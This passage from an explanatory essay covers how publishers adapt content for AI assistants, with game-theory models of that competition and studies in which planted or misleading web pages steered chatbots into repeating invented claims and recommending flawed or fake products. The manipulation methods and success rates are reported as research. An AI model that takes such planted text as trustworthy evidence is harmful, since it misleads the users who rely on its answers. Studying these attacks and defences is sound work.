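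A few weeks later, Time was selling advertisements for AI systems to read. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers, according to Digiday. Each advertisement is a list of questions and answers about the client. Mobian generates the text from the client's brief and turns it into a PDF for people to read and approve. The text then goes into the Markdown version of a Time page, where only bots can see it, according to Fast Company Middle East. Each page carries one advertisement.

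Time labels these advertisements as sponsored and names the client. The bot receives the label, but the person who asked the question learns of it only if the assistant passes it on. If it doesn't, a bank's description of itself may look like Time's reporting. The bank is presumably paying for the association with Time, since it could put the same questions and answers on its own website for free.

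Nobody has shown that the advertisements work. Mobian tests each one by asking AI search engines the advertisement's own questions and scoring the answers. This can show whether the text affects those answers, but customers may never ask the same questions. Digiday notes that assistants may come to ignore or penalize such material.

Axios's chief revenue officer, Jacquelyn Cameron, was in Cannes too, telling potential partners why Axios does well in AI answers. Several studies had ranked it among the most cited news sources, and by July it was in early talks with advertisers about products based on its visibility in those answers. Digiday's *AI visibility is becoming publishers' newest currency* lists Forbes, Future, The Washington Post and three German media groups as working on similar offers. These plans are well documented because executives describe them in public, but the executives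 are looking for customers when they do. Time's first announcement had brought in about half a dozen inquiries.

### Blocking, paywalls and silence

Other publishers have tried to keep their work away from AI systems. A website's robots.txt file lists the crawlers that should stay out, but crawlers can ignore it. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research that Abu-Fadel cites. In a newer count reported by Digiday, 56.4% of news publishers blocked at least one AI crawler.

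In Zhao and Berman's data, almost 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked AI crawlers, but fewer than 10% of top retailers did. Retailers have less reason to block crawlers because they want assistants to repeat what they publish, whereas newspapers want to be paid for it. Blocking therefore increases the share of what assistants can read that comes from publishers with something to sell, even if nobody publishes anything new.

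It may also cost the newspapers readers. About three quarters of the 30 newspaper websites in Zhao and Berman's main sample blocked an OpenAI crawler, but they did so at different times. This allowed the researchers to compare each group of blockers with sites that had not blocked yet:

effect = (change in log visits at sites that blocked) − (change over the same weeks at sites that had not)

If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, blocking reduced traffic by about 7% within six weeks. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one of the three 95% intervals excluded zero. After about 20 weeks, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

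Zhao and Berman suggest that assistants mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. It is puzzling how quickly visits fell, because in 2023 ChatGPT answered most questions from its training, and a new block can't remove articles from a model that has already learned from them. The researchers did rule out several other explanations. For example, they found no sign that publishers blocked crawlers because their traffic was already falling, and most sites made no other changes to their robots.txt files at the time.

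Publishers are divided over whether to block AI crawlers. The Atlantic's publisher, Alice McKown, argued in Axios' *Brands told to act fast on AI commerce* (2026) that AI companies will pay only publishers willing to block them. Executives who spoke anonymously to Digiday were wondering whether their blocks now reduce their visibility too much. Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine publisher People Inc, complained in Axios' *AI is the biggest threat to media — and the biggest buyer* (2026) that blocking Google isn't a real option, because Google uses the same crawler for search and AI. Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA suggests a compromise similar to a paywall, with publishers protecting their premium journalism and leaving their free articles open.

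Some people publish less. Zhao and Berman cite earlier studies in which people contributed less to online knowledge communities after generative AI arrived. Someone who gets a programming answer from a chatbot has no reason to post the question on a forum, so nobody there writes an answer that a later assistant could find. Newspapers showed no such decline in the period that Zhao and Berman studied, and the share of their job advertisements for editorial work rose.

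### Writing for the next model

A few writers with nothing to sell want AI systems to read them. The economist Tyler Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025 that he had written his latest book mostly for AIs, though he was happy for humans to read it. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that people who write online get a small say in what future models will be like. Both hope that models will learn their ideas in training, so blocking training crawlers would defeat the purpose.

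These writers get almost no feedback. A hotel owner can ask an assistant about her town every evening, but someone who writes for a future model may wait years and still not know whether an essay made a difference. They can't learn by trial and error, so their writing probably reflects what they imagine a model needs, such as more context and fewer unstated assumptions. Cowen and Branwen are reliable sources on their own motives, but it is unclear how many others write for this reason.

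### How publishers learn what works

Most publishers can't see why an assistant chose a page, so they buy tracking tools. These tools repeatedly send an assistant a fixed set of questions and record which brands and pages appear in the answers. Forbes uses one called Profound, which covers thousands of questions. The results depend on which questions the tool asks and how it counts a mention. Howard complains that the vendors' numbers "are all different", so Time instead shows advertisers how many AI bots visit its site. Bot visits are easier to count but further from what advertisers want to know, since a bot may collect a page that no answer uses.

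Agencies base advice on such numbers. Eeman has seen countless GEO playbooks that contradict one another, and publishers told Digiday that some vendors guarantee "top citations" without a credible way to deliver them. In China, vendors also use GEO to find their own customers. Since 2025, 264 of the main accounts in *GEOHunter* have published 2,628 promotional articles whose titles advertise GEO services.

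Publishers also copy one another. *GEOHunter* found near-identical titles promising a top ten of anti-wrinkle products 751 times across 215 accounts. In 2025 Seer Interactive found many SEO agencies that had published lists of the best SEO agencies on their own websites and ranked themselves first. The lists often named the same rivals further down. Seer wondered whether the agencies had let AI write the lists and kept whichever names it produced. If so, assistants were citing lists that other AI systems had helped write.

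### When the belief is wrong

Claims about assistants can change as people repeat them. In May 2026 Muck Rack, which sells software for public relations, reported that 84% of AI citations went to "earned" media and 27% to journalism. At the Cannes event in June, a marketing executive said that 84% went to publishers, meaning companies like those in the audience. Anyone who believed her would have overestimated journalism's share about threefold, just as Time and Axios were setting their prices.

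Cameron told the same event that AI systems often take only the top 30% of an article. Axios has little reason to doubt this, since it would make the Axios house style ideal. Some evidence favours putting a summary at the top, but an SEO researcher whom Allsopp consulted found that the amount of text a model takes varies with the website and the page.

Honest data can mislead people too. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) analysed two million citations of ten thousand pages and, like Chen and Koudas, found that the apparent advantage of question blocks and structured data vanished or reversed among pages on the same website. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An invented example with two websites of 100 pages each shows how it works:

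| | Pages with a question block | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Popular website | 80 pages, 10 citations each | 20 pages, 11 citations each |
| Obscure website | 20 pages, 1 citation each | 80 pages, 2 citations each |
| Average for both | 8.2 citations | 3.8 citations |

On each website, pages with question blocks do slightly worse than pages without them. When the sites are combined, the pages with question blocks seem to do more than twice as well, because most of them are on the popular site. An agency that looked only at the combined figures in the bottom row would tell every client to add question blocks.

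A client who follows this advice may never discover that it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 hotels add question blocks that have no effect. Citations vary so much that perhaps 400 hotels get more of them the next month and 400 get fewer. The owners who got more keep their questions and recommend the idea to others. Some of those who got fewer decide that they need better questions, and a year later hotel websites are full of invented questions.

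The Chinese network may be selling something similar. Its main Bilibili accounts published 2.8 times as many promotional articles in 2025 as in 2024. But in a test of 14 brands on eight assistants, brands with more articles in the previous year were no more likely to appear in the answers. A test of so few brands could easily have missed a moderate effect, though a separate test of 40 brands gave the same result. If volume doesn't help, a vendor that charges by the article has a financial reason not to tell its customers.

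A false belief about which pages assistants choose could become true. If the most careful publishers all add question blocks because they think assistants are more likely to choose pages that have them, a search system trained on their pages might learn to treat question blocks as a sign of quality.

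## What happens when every publisher adapts?

Suppose the Heron and the Anchor are the only hotels in Port Ellery, and an assistant gives them 100 units of exposure a month between them. With their present pages, each gets 50. If only one rewrites its page, it gets 65 and the other gets 35. If both rewrite, neither stands out and each gets 50 again. A month of rewriting costs a hotel the value of 5 units of exposure. The table shows each hotel's exposure minus the cost of any rewriting, with the Heron's result first.

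| | Anchor leaves its page alone | Anchor rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Heron leaves its page alone | 50, 50 | 35, 60 |
| Heron rewrites | 60, 35 | 45, 45 |

The Heron's owner does better by rewriting her page, whatever the Anchor does. If the Anchor leaves its page alone, rewriting lifts her from 50 to 60, and if the Anchor rewrites, it lifts her from 35 to 45. The same reasoning applies to the Anchor's owner, so both rewrite and both end up with 45, which is 5 less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result is also an equilibrium, a state that is stable because no publisher can gain by changing its own content while the others keep theirs, but that isn't necessarily good for any of them.

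The result changes if rewriting makes the answers better. Suppose the new pages mention dogs and ferries, and more travellers start using the assistant. The total rises to 110 if one hotel rewrites and to 120 if both do, and the hotels split it in the same proportions as before. If only one rewrites, she has 66.5 left and her rival has 38.5. If both rewrite, each has 55 left, which is more than the original 50. Rewriting is therefore still the better choice whatever the other hotel does. Both hotels gain if rewriting adds more to the total than the 10 units they spent on it together. The owners have the same reason to rewrite whether they make cosmetic changes, which leave the total unchanged, or honest improvements, which can increase it.

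### When the total shrinks

Deception can reduce publishers' total exposure. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) created web pages for four competing products and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one. They varied how many of the pages contained text designed to manipulate the model. An honest seller could win more recommendations by cheating, no matter how many others already were. But when all the sellers cheated, they did worse than when none did. One reason was that Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity was running, often refused to recommend anything after reading several manipulated pages. The hotels lost only the effort they spent on rewriting, whereas these sellers also lost exposure. The researchers told the assistants to search a test site built for the study, so the model was sure to see every manipulated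 page, which isn't guaranteed on the open web.

Ordinary rewriting seems to be less destructive. Puerto and colleagues saw the average gain shrink towards zero as a method spread, but *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) reports a somewhat worse result from the 2023 benchmark with newer models. As the share of competitors who rewrote rose from zero to 80%, every older method lost visibility. At 80%, the methods that made only one kind of change scored lower than an unmodified page had when nobody was rewriting. Unmodified pages also lost visibility, scoring 17.99 against rewritten competitors, when an equal fifth of the answer would be 20. Since the shares of an answer add up to 100%, other pages must have gained what these lost, presumably those with the strongest rewrites.

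Martinez argues that tests of a single page can't predict what will happen once a method is common. He recommends testing each method with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the pages using it, and measuring the effects on both the pages that use it and those that don't.

### Could publishers agree to hold back?

The two hotels compete every month, so their owners might benefit from restraint. Suppose each owner leaves her page alone as long as the other does, but rewrites it every month once the other has rewritten hers. The owner who rewrites first gains 10 extra units once, then loses 5 units in every later month. She benefits overall only if she values next month's exposure at less than two thirds of this month's.

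Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, analyses manipulation as a repeated game of this kind. Publishers are more likely to show restraint when they care about the future or when manipulation is expensive. But making manipulation less reliable can encourage it. In Hu's model, the market shrinks when several attacks succeed together, and the prospect of that damage deters attackers. A partial defence weakens this deterrent by making joint success much rarer. If two independent attacks each work 90% of the time, both work 81% of the time. If a defence cuts each attack's success rate to 50%, both work only 25% of the time.

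The model assumes that each publisher can see whether the other cheated, which Hu acknowledges is the most favorable case for restraint. The Heron's owner can read the Anchor's new page, but she can't tell whether her rival wrote it for guests or for the assistant. A truce among the hundreds of companies that sell project management software is even harder to imagine.

### A price for leaving the original page

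Real publishers can also change their pages a little or a lot. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, built a model that allows for this. Each publisher has an original page, the one she would like to publish, and her utility is

utility = share of the credit − λ × distance from the original page

When the assistant cites its sources, it divides credit among them in shares that add up to 1. The number λ measures how much a publisher minds moving away from what she wanted to say. It might be close to zero for a hotel that only wants bookings and much higher for a newspaper.

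Pages, questions and answers are points in a space, and the distance between two points measures how much they differ. The answer is a blend of the answer the assistant would give without any pages and the average of the pages it uses. Pages closer to the answer get more credit. A publisher who edits her page therefore moves the answer slightly, which changes every other page's distance from it.

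The simplest rule gives all the credit to the closest page. It resembles the probability ranking principle, which underlies most search engines and puts the page most likely to be relevant first. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proved that this principle may no longer be the best policy once publishers change their pages in response to it. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) gave a short proof that an equilibrium may not exist under this principle.

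In the example, two hotels, the Anchor and the Heron, have pages on a line from 0 to 1. Both original pages are at 0 and the traveller's question is at 1. Distance is the square of the gap between two points, and a hotel's utility is its credit minus a penalty of λ = 0.6 times its page's distance from the original. At first the hotels tie and get 0.5 each. If the Anchor moves to 0.1, it wins all the credit for a penalty of 0.006. The Heron then moves to 0.2, the Anchor to 0.3, and so on until the Heron reaches 1, where its utility is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the Anchor can't overtake it. The Anchor could match it, but half the credit would be less than the penalty, so it returns to its original page. The Heron can then move back to 0.5, keep all the credit and raise its utility to 0.85. But then the Anchor can overtake it at 0.6, and the race starts again.

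The race never ends because a tiny edit can move all the credit from one page to another. A softmax rule, which is common in machine learning, shares the credit more smoothly:

share of a page = e^(−β × its distance) / (the sum of e^(−β × distance) over all pages)

If two pages are 0.1 and 0.3 away from the answer and β is 1, they get 55% and 45% of the credit. If β is 20, they get 98% and 2%, so the closest page gets almost everything. Dekel and colleagues prove that when β is high enough, publishers can in some cases keep finding profitable changes forever. With β at 1, publishers in their simulations usually reached an equilibrium, and they always did when the assistant used every page.

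Only a linear rule comes with a guarantee. With n publishers, it is

share of a page = 1/n + m × (average distance of the other pages − its own distance)

where m sets how strongly the rule rewards closeness. For two pages, m can be at most 1/2, which would give the pages in the last example 60% and 40%.

Under this rule, neither hotel in the race has a reason to overtake the other. The Heron's best position balances the credit it gains by moving towards the question against the penalty for leaving its original page, and the Anchor's position doesn't affect that balance. With m at 1/2 and λ at 0.6, the best position is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45, so both hotels move there and stop.

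In the newer model, publishers' choices affect one another because the answer moves with their pages. The linear rule still works because it has a potential function, a single number for the whole group that rises by exactly as much as any one publisher gains from changing her page. Every profitable change raises this number, so a series of them can never lead back to where it started. The number has a maximum, so publishers who ignore very small gains must eventually run out of changes worth making. With three or more publishers, the number also rises as pages move closer together, so this stable rule can favour pages that resemble one another.

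This guarantee assumes that the assistant uses every publisher's page, which real assistants don't do. If an assistant retrieves only the closest few pages, such as about two dozen from the whole web, a small edit can move a page into or out of the selection and abruptly change the answer. Dekel and colleagues give an example of this kind of retrieval in which the publishers never settle, even under the linear rule.

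### Stable rules and useful answers

A stable rule is not always best for users. Dekel and colleagues simulated five publishers who took turns improving their pages for up to 1,000 rounds. They measured how close the answer came to the question and how close the credited pages came to the answer. Giving all the credit to the closest page almost never led to an equilibrium, yet in most settings it did best on both measures. Continued competition brings pages closer to what people are asking, but publishers have to keep revising them. But when the answer depended entirely on the publishers' pages, this rule gave less relevant answers than the other two.

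Using more pages made the system more stable and left publishers better off, but using more than two made the answers less relevant, because pages further from the question influenced the answers. The best rule therefore depends on how much publishers' interests count relative to users'. In the researchers' calculations, giving everything to the closest page was best when publishers' interests mattered little, the linear rule was best when the two had similar weight, and the softmax rule was best when publishers' interests mattered a lot.

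Madmon and colleagues had found the opposite for ordinary search. In their simulations, instability hurt users in the long run, and users did better under the softmax rule than under ranking purely by relevance. The two models are similar, so their different results suggest that the effect on users depends on details such as how an assistant combines its sources.

A system can also settle into a bad state. In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026), software agents wrote short profiles of websites and competed for an assistant to select their site, while the documents on the sites stayed the same. By the last 20 days of activity, the profiles had almost stopped changing, so the agents were close to a harmful equilibrium. Each agent learned only from the times the assistant had selected its site. Claims about what a site could offer kept winning selections even if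 the assistant never cited the documents behind them, and these claims piled up in the profiles.

### Several questions at once

A hotel's page has to serve travellers who ask about dogs, ferries and parking. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, showed that when publishers compete for several questions with one page, there can be no equilibrium, even if everyone knows the ranking rule. In their model, a page ranks higher for a question as it devotes a larger share of its text to that question, up to a point after which more text lowers its ranking.

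Suppose the peak is 60% of the page. The Anchor divides its space almost equally between dogs, ferries and parking, at 34%, 33% and 33%. The Heron can win dogs and ferries with 40%, 40% and 20%. The Anchor replies with 45% on dogs, nothing on ferries and 55% on parking, and wins dogs and parking. The Heron then splits its page between dogs and ferries and leads again. With two publishers and three questions, no equilibrium exists whenever the peak is above half the page. But if there are at least as many publishers as questions, an equilibrium always exists, because each publisher can specialize. An assistant that turns one question into a dozen searches gives publishers more searches to compete for, though most subjects also have far more than two publishers on the web.

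Search engines can try to make their results more varied, which ought to discourage publishers from all writing the same page. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* that the outcome depends on the method. One common method favours pages that cover aspects of a question that higher-ranked pages have neglected. With this method, if half of all travellers care about dogs and the other half about the ferry, every hotel does best by publishing a page split evenly between the two, whatever its rivals do, so the pages end up identical.

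Another method penalizes pages for resembling those above them, so a copy gains nothing. Two publishers settle on different pages under this method, but with three or more there may be no equilibrium. Reinman and colleagues solved this by ranking each page by what a reader would gain from it after reading the pages above, which guarantees an equilibrium. In the version that penalizes resemblance, the pages also differ. The proof assumes that publishers know the ranking rule and gain exactly as much as readers do. The second assumption fails when, for example, a hotel wins a booking with a misleading page.

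### Copying the winner

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) studied how people behave when they don't know the ranking rule, using ranking competitions among 52 students. Each student competed for three of 31 search queries, usually against four others, with texts of up to 150 words. After each of eight rounds, the students saw the ranking and everyone's texts and could then revise their own. High ranks earned bonus points towards their course grade.

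The students copied winners. The researchers looked at texts that had lost at least four times in a row before winning, and compared them with the winners of those rounds on features such as the share of query words they contained. The losing texts moved closer to the winners on these features, whether they had started above or below them. The lead changed often, and most students never held first place for more than three rounds in a row. When the lead changed, a statistical model given no information about the ranking formula could often predict the new winner, mainly from how the losers had changed their texts in relation to the last winner's. It classified 87.8% of the texts correctly, compared with 75.3% for a forecast that all of them would lose.

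Raifer and colleagues also showed why copying is sensible. Suppose the ranking depends on how often a page mentions the ferry, and there is some best number of mentions. The Heron's page has two and loses to the Anchor's, which has six. The best number must be higher than two, or the Heron would have won. The Heron's owner can't tell whether it is four or nine, but she knows she should move towards six. Going straight to nine would be a bigger change, and it might be unnecessary. The real formula that ranked the students' pages had no single best value for each feature, but the students acted much as if it did.

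In theory, publishers who know the rule can keep changing their pages forever, while publishers who don't know it have a reason to copy whoever is winning. The hotel owner's situation is closer to the students', but they saw the complete ranking after every round, and she sees only a few answers that vary by chance. She may therefore copy a page that did well only by chance.

### A planted winner

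Goren and Tennenholtz tested how far copying could mislead a group. They ran 240 five-round competitions with 100 students. In some, they put a text of their own in first place regardless of its merits. In others, they left the ranking alone for comparison.

When the planted texts were very short, averaging 30 words, the students' texts shrank sharply over the first four rounds. When the planted text avoided the words of the query, for example by calling Barbados "Bimshire", the students removed those words from their own texts. They trusted the top-ranked example more than their course, which had taught them that search engines look for query words. The formula that ranked their texts did reward those words. When the planted text did not answer the query, such as a text about pirates for a query about the history of Barbados, the students' texts also became much less relevant.

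The researchers also steered the students without giving them an example to copy. In some competitions, they adjusted the ranking formula to favour one narrow topic, such as the Barbados flag, and the students' texts drifted towards it over the five rounds. This case most resembles an AI assistant's preference for certain sources, because nobody told the students what the formula favoured.

In the last round or two, students began to unlearn some of the false lessons. They put query words back, probably because removing them had not helped. They could learn this quickly because they saw clear results every round. Hotel owners with useless question blocks will presumably take longer to learn that the blocks don't help.

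### When language models compete

Language models also copy winners. Nachimovsky and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found this behaviour among people, language models and mixed groups, and warn that it makes the available documents less diverse.

Language models may produce more uniform pages than people do. *CSP* (2025) compares contests among language models with a contest among students that used the same ranking formula. The models' texts were more alike from the start. The students' texts became similar faster over the rounds, but their least similar texts were still further apart than the models' least similar texts. The models' texts may have been more alike because the models had similar settings, as if one person had entered the contest several times. In *RLRF* (2025), five agents built on Mistral's language models competed, and the researchers gradually replaced ordinary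 agents with ones trained on feedback from the ranker. The texts grew more alike over the rounds in every version, and generally more so with more trained agents. Adding trained agents made no significant difference to the ranking scores.

Nachimovsky and Raiber found something different when people used AI tools. They held competitions over ten rounds with 84 students and bots that ran on GPT-3.5, and let the students use AI tools in only some of the competitions. Students copied winners with or without the tools, but those with AI tools wrote texts that were less similar to the previous round's, even though 24 of the 44 prompts they shared with the researchers gave the tool a winning text to work from.

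These findings are compatible. The students chose their own tools and wrote their own prompts, while the agents in the other contests were close copies of one another. Nachimovsky and Raiber also measured similarity by shared vocabulary, and a chatbot can easily produce the same content in different words. If every hotel in Port Ellery hires the same agency, their pages will probably look more like the agents' than the students'.

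The ranking system affects how many versions of a query one page can win. In the same competitions, an older kind of ranker that combined nine measurable features of a text put at least 65% of winning texts first for all three versions of a query. With a neural ranker, a language model trained to judge relevance, fewer than 9% won all three. A student could therefore copy a winner and still lose on a slightly different wording of the same question with the neural ranker. The more an assistant's search resembles the neural ranker, the harder it will be for one style of page to win everywhere.

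The way results are ranked can also make copying less attractive. Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) found in *Search results diversification in competitive search* that publishers copied winners less when rankings rewarded variety as well as relevance. But such rankings can leave publishers without an equilibrium, so they may keep changing what they publish.

### What the models leave out

None of these models accounts for whether a page is true. A page is good if it is close to the question, and "three minutes from the ferry" is as close to a traveller's question as "twenty minutes from the ferry", whichever is true. The penalty for changing the original page could represent a publisher's honesty, but then dishonest publishers would just be those with a low λ, who can change their pages to whatever earns credit. Neither of the models' measures of user benefit includes the harm from false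 information, such as a traveller missing the ferry.

Dekel and colleagues' simulation represents money only as exposure, although the same mention can be worth much more to a hotel than to a newspaper. They also gave all five simulated publishers the same λ, even though a large chain can pay for far more rewriting than a nine-room hotel. Martinez describes a separate model in which citations and payments together can keep creators putting effort into their work.

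The models also have only one assistant with one fixed rule. A publisher who wants ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's ordinary search all to select the same page is much like a hotel competing for several questions, so there may be no equilibrium even if there would be one with each assistant alone. This matters less if the assistants largely favor the same pages. Their rules also change, often within months, so publishers may still be adapting to one rule when the next arrives.

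Finally, the number of publishers never changes. In the hotel game, a third hotel that also rewrites would cut each one's exposure to about 33, or 28 after subtracting the 5 units spent on rewriting. If anyone could join by rewriting, new publishers would have a reason to keep joining until there were 20 in total, each spending 5 units to gain 5. Joining takes very little in China, where an account with nine followers can publish a ranked list of bicycles. Publishers can also leave. A local blogger who no longer gets enough visitors may stop writing about Port Ellery. The hotels would then share the blogger's exposure, and the assistant would have only the hotels' own pages to draw on.

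## Does the adapted content make answers better or worse?

Now that the Heron states on its page that it takes dogs, a traveller with a dog can get a better answer. Much GEO advice is to add things that human readers also want, such as real sources, exact figures and a conclusion near the top. If publishers follow it honestly, assistants have better material to work with.

### Better pages, better answers

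Wu and colleagues tested how adapted pages affect answers using AutoGEO, their system for rewriting pages to suit a model's apparent preferences. Besides the rewritten page's visibility, they measured the quality of the whole answer in six ways. Two measures are the share of a reference answer's key points that the answer covers and the share it contradicts. Citation precision is how often a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, and citation recall is the share of the answer's claims that have a supporting citation. The other two are grades for clarity and insight. A language model does the grading.

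When a Gemini model answered research questions from five pages, rewriting one of the pages raised its visibility, a measure that combines word count and position, from 20.2% to 43.8%. The answers also scored slightly higher on quality, though gains this small may be chance. They covered 42.4% of the key points instead of 40.3%, citation precision rose from 96.1% to 97.0%, and the insight grade rose from 51.1 to 53.8. Pages that started with the least visibility rose from 9.5% to 35.8%, so small sites might gain on large ones, as they seemed to in the 2023 experiment. Two manipulative methods based on Nestaas and colleagues' attacks raised visibility only to about 31%, and the answers covered slightly fewer key points than before.

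Claude 3 Haiku was an exception. Its citation precision on research questions fell from 96.5% to 85.0%, meaning more of its citations led to pages that didn't support what it had written. The visibility measures count every sentence that cites a page, so a page can score higher by being cited for claims it doesn't support.

None of the six measures checks whether the pages are accurate. An answer that faithfully repeats an invented statistic gets full marks for precision. The reference answers offer some protection against this, but only one of the three question sets had them.

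Research on shopping is similarly encouraging. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) had language models rank products and looked for rewrites of the listings that moved a product up. The most effective rewrites kept the facts, brought out concrete attributes, made comparison easier and used words that likely buyers would use. The researchers also tried to manipulate the ranking, but once they added a simple defence, the models rewarded better content instead. They caution that publicly available models only approximate the systems that shops use, and that they haven't shown the results to be fair to all sellers or buyers.

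### One page on an empty subject

A data void is a question or search term that few or no reliable pages address. Whoever publishes the first page on it may determine the answer. For their October 2026 study, Guerra and colleagues invented 56 claims to fit such voids, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one page for each claim and, 25 days later, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

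The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. The website it was on mattered most. Pages on a long-established site appeared in 56% of answers, while pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to find never appeared.

The features that GEO consultants recommend made no detectable difference. Forty-six of the pages had a summary, statistics, citations, technical terms and safety guidance, while ten had none of these. The researchers could rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect. A page with no competitors apparently doesn't need to be well optimized, so data voids would be a problem even without GEO.

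Only 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page expressed any doubt about it. A sceptical question made a warning more likely, but even then Gemini gave one in only 5 of 17 answers. Asking sceptically or choosing another assistant did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

These results apply to people who have already heard the false claim, because every question contained it or its invented terms. A traveller who asks for a hotel near the harbour hasn't heard such a claim. The researchers also used only harmless claims, and assistants may be more careful with dangerous ones.

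*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes another field test, in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools already cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

In the best-known test, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website in February 2026 that ranked technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes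 to write, and Claude was the only assistant it didn't fool.

Germain's test shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. He also told Scientific American that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cites a blog post in which a company ranks itself first. He was probably thinking of Allsopp's figure, which also covers lists by third parties.

### Doctors and reviews that don't exist

A page can also look trustworthy because its author has invented the evidence. Assistants can recognize a statistic, a doctor's name or a customer review, but they often can't tell whether the doctor exists. World Internet Conference (2026) lists mass-published sponsored articles, made-up product reviews and invented expert credentials among the methods revealed by the March 2026 television programme that exposed China's GEO trade. CGTN (2026), which belongs to the state broadcaster that aired the programme,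 warned that misleading advertisements can turn into "standard answers".

In the programme's main demonstration, a man from the industry made up a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with technically impossible features. He used software to generate more than ten articles about it, and within days two AI models ranked it highly, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that chatbots were still recommending the wristband to some users a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots later said it wasn't real.

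One success on television is weak evidence of how often such campaigns work, and *GEOHunter*'s small tests found no benefit from publishing more articles. A product with an unusual name may also be easier to promote than a face cream with many competitors.

The trade continued after the publicity. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that more people knew about it than before and that vendors had given it politer names, such as "source management". A vendor typically asks the assistants about a client before and after a campaign. If the brand appears only the second time, the vendor considers the job basically done, and nobody has to check whether the answer has become more accurate.

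Chatbots have also relied on invented medical evidence. A researcher made up a skin condition called bixonimania to test AI, and several popular chatbots treated it as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Germain found answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had put online.

### A flawed product in the top three

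In most shopping questions, there is no void to fill. The assistant has pages on many products, and one seller's page is misleading. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, measured how much damage that one page can do. They wrote 600 requests for products such as office chairs and baby monitors, then used ChatGPT's shopping tool to collect candidates and sources. GPT-5.5 split each request into firm requirements and weaker preferences, and the researchers scored each product by

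utility = α × share of requirements met + (1 − α) × match with preferences − penalties

The penalties cover problems such as missing evidence and safety concerns. Any product that meets all the requirements ranks above any that doesn't, and products within each group are ranked by utility. For example, with α at 0.5, a hotel that meets one of two requirements, matches the preferences at 0.8 and has no penalties scores 0.65, but it ranks below every hotel that meets both requirements.

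For each request, the researchers picked three products that weren't among the best choices. They rewrote one seller's page for one of these products at a time, producing an honest version and several that were each misleading in a different way. A misleading page might claim a feature that the product lacks, leave out an important limitation or pose as an independent buying guide. All the other pages stayed truthful. The table gives averages for the eight misleading versions meant to resemble what real sellers might publish.

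| Model | Flawed product in top three, honest page | Flawed product in top three, misleading page | First choice breaks a requirement, honest page | First choice breaks a requirement, misleading page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

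Honest rewriting barely promoted the flawed products and may have helped buyers. With the sellers' original pages, Gemma's first choice broke a requirement in 22.7% of cases, compared with 16.9% after an honest rewrite. Qwen improved by a similar amount, but Devstral did slightly worse. The honest pages included the relevant limitation, which probably made it easier for a model to reject the product.

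The misleading page rarely pushed the good products out of the top three. With Gemma, the top three still included at least one of the best choices 67.9% of the time, down from 71.2%. A buyer who takes the first recommendation usually ends up with something unsuitable, but comparing all three gives a fair chance of finding a good product.

Wen and colleagues also traced how the page misled Gemma. Answers that relied on the misleading evidence overlooked the product's flaw in 54.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for other answers. Even when Gemma still recognized the flaw, the product reached the top three 58.6% of the time.

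The most effective defence was to make the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking anything. This cut the flawed product's appearances in the top three to 49.9% for Gemma, 39.1% for Qwen and 73.2% for Devstral, which were still many times the rates with honest pages. Asking for reasons and citations was less reliable and raised Qwen's rate from 78.3% to 85.8%. A model can accurately cite a page for a false claim if the seller wrote the page.

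This test had no search step, so the model always received the misleading page, and only one seller misled it at a time. But the results qualify the good news from *E-GEO*, because a model that rewards concrete attributes will also reward invented ones unless it can check them.

### Forum posts and research agents

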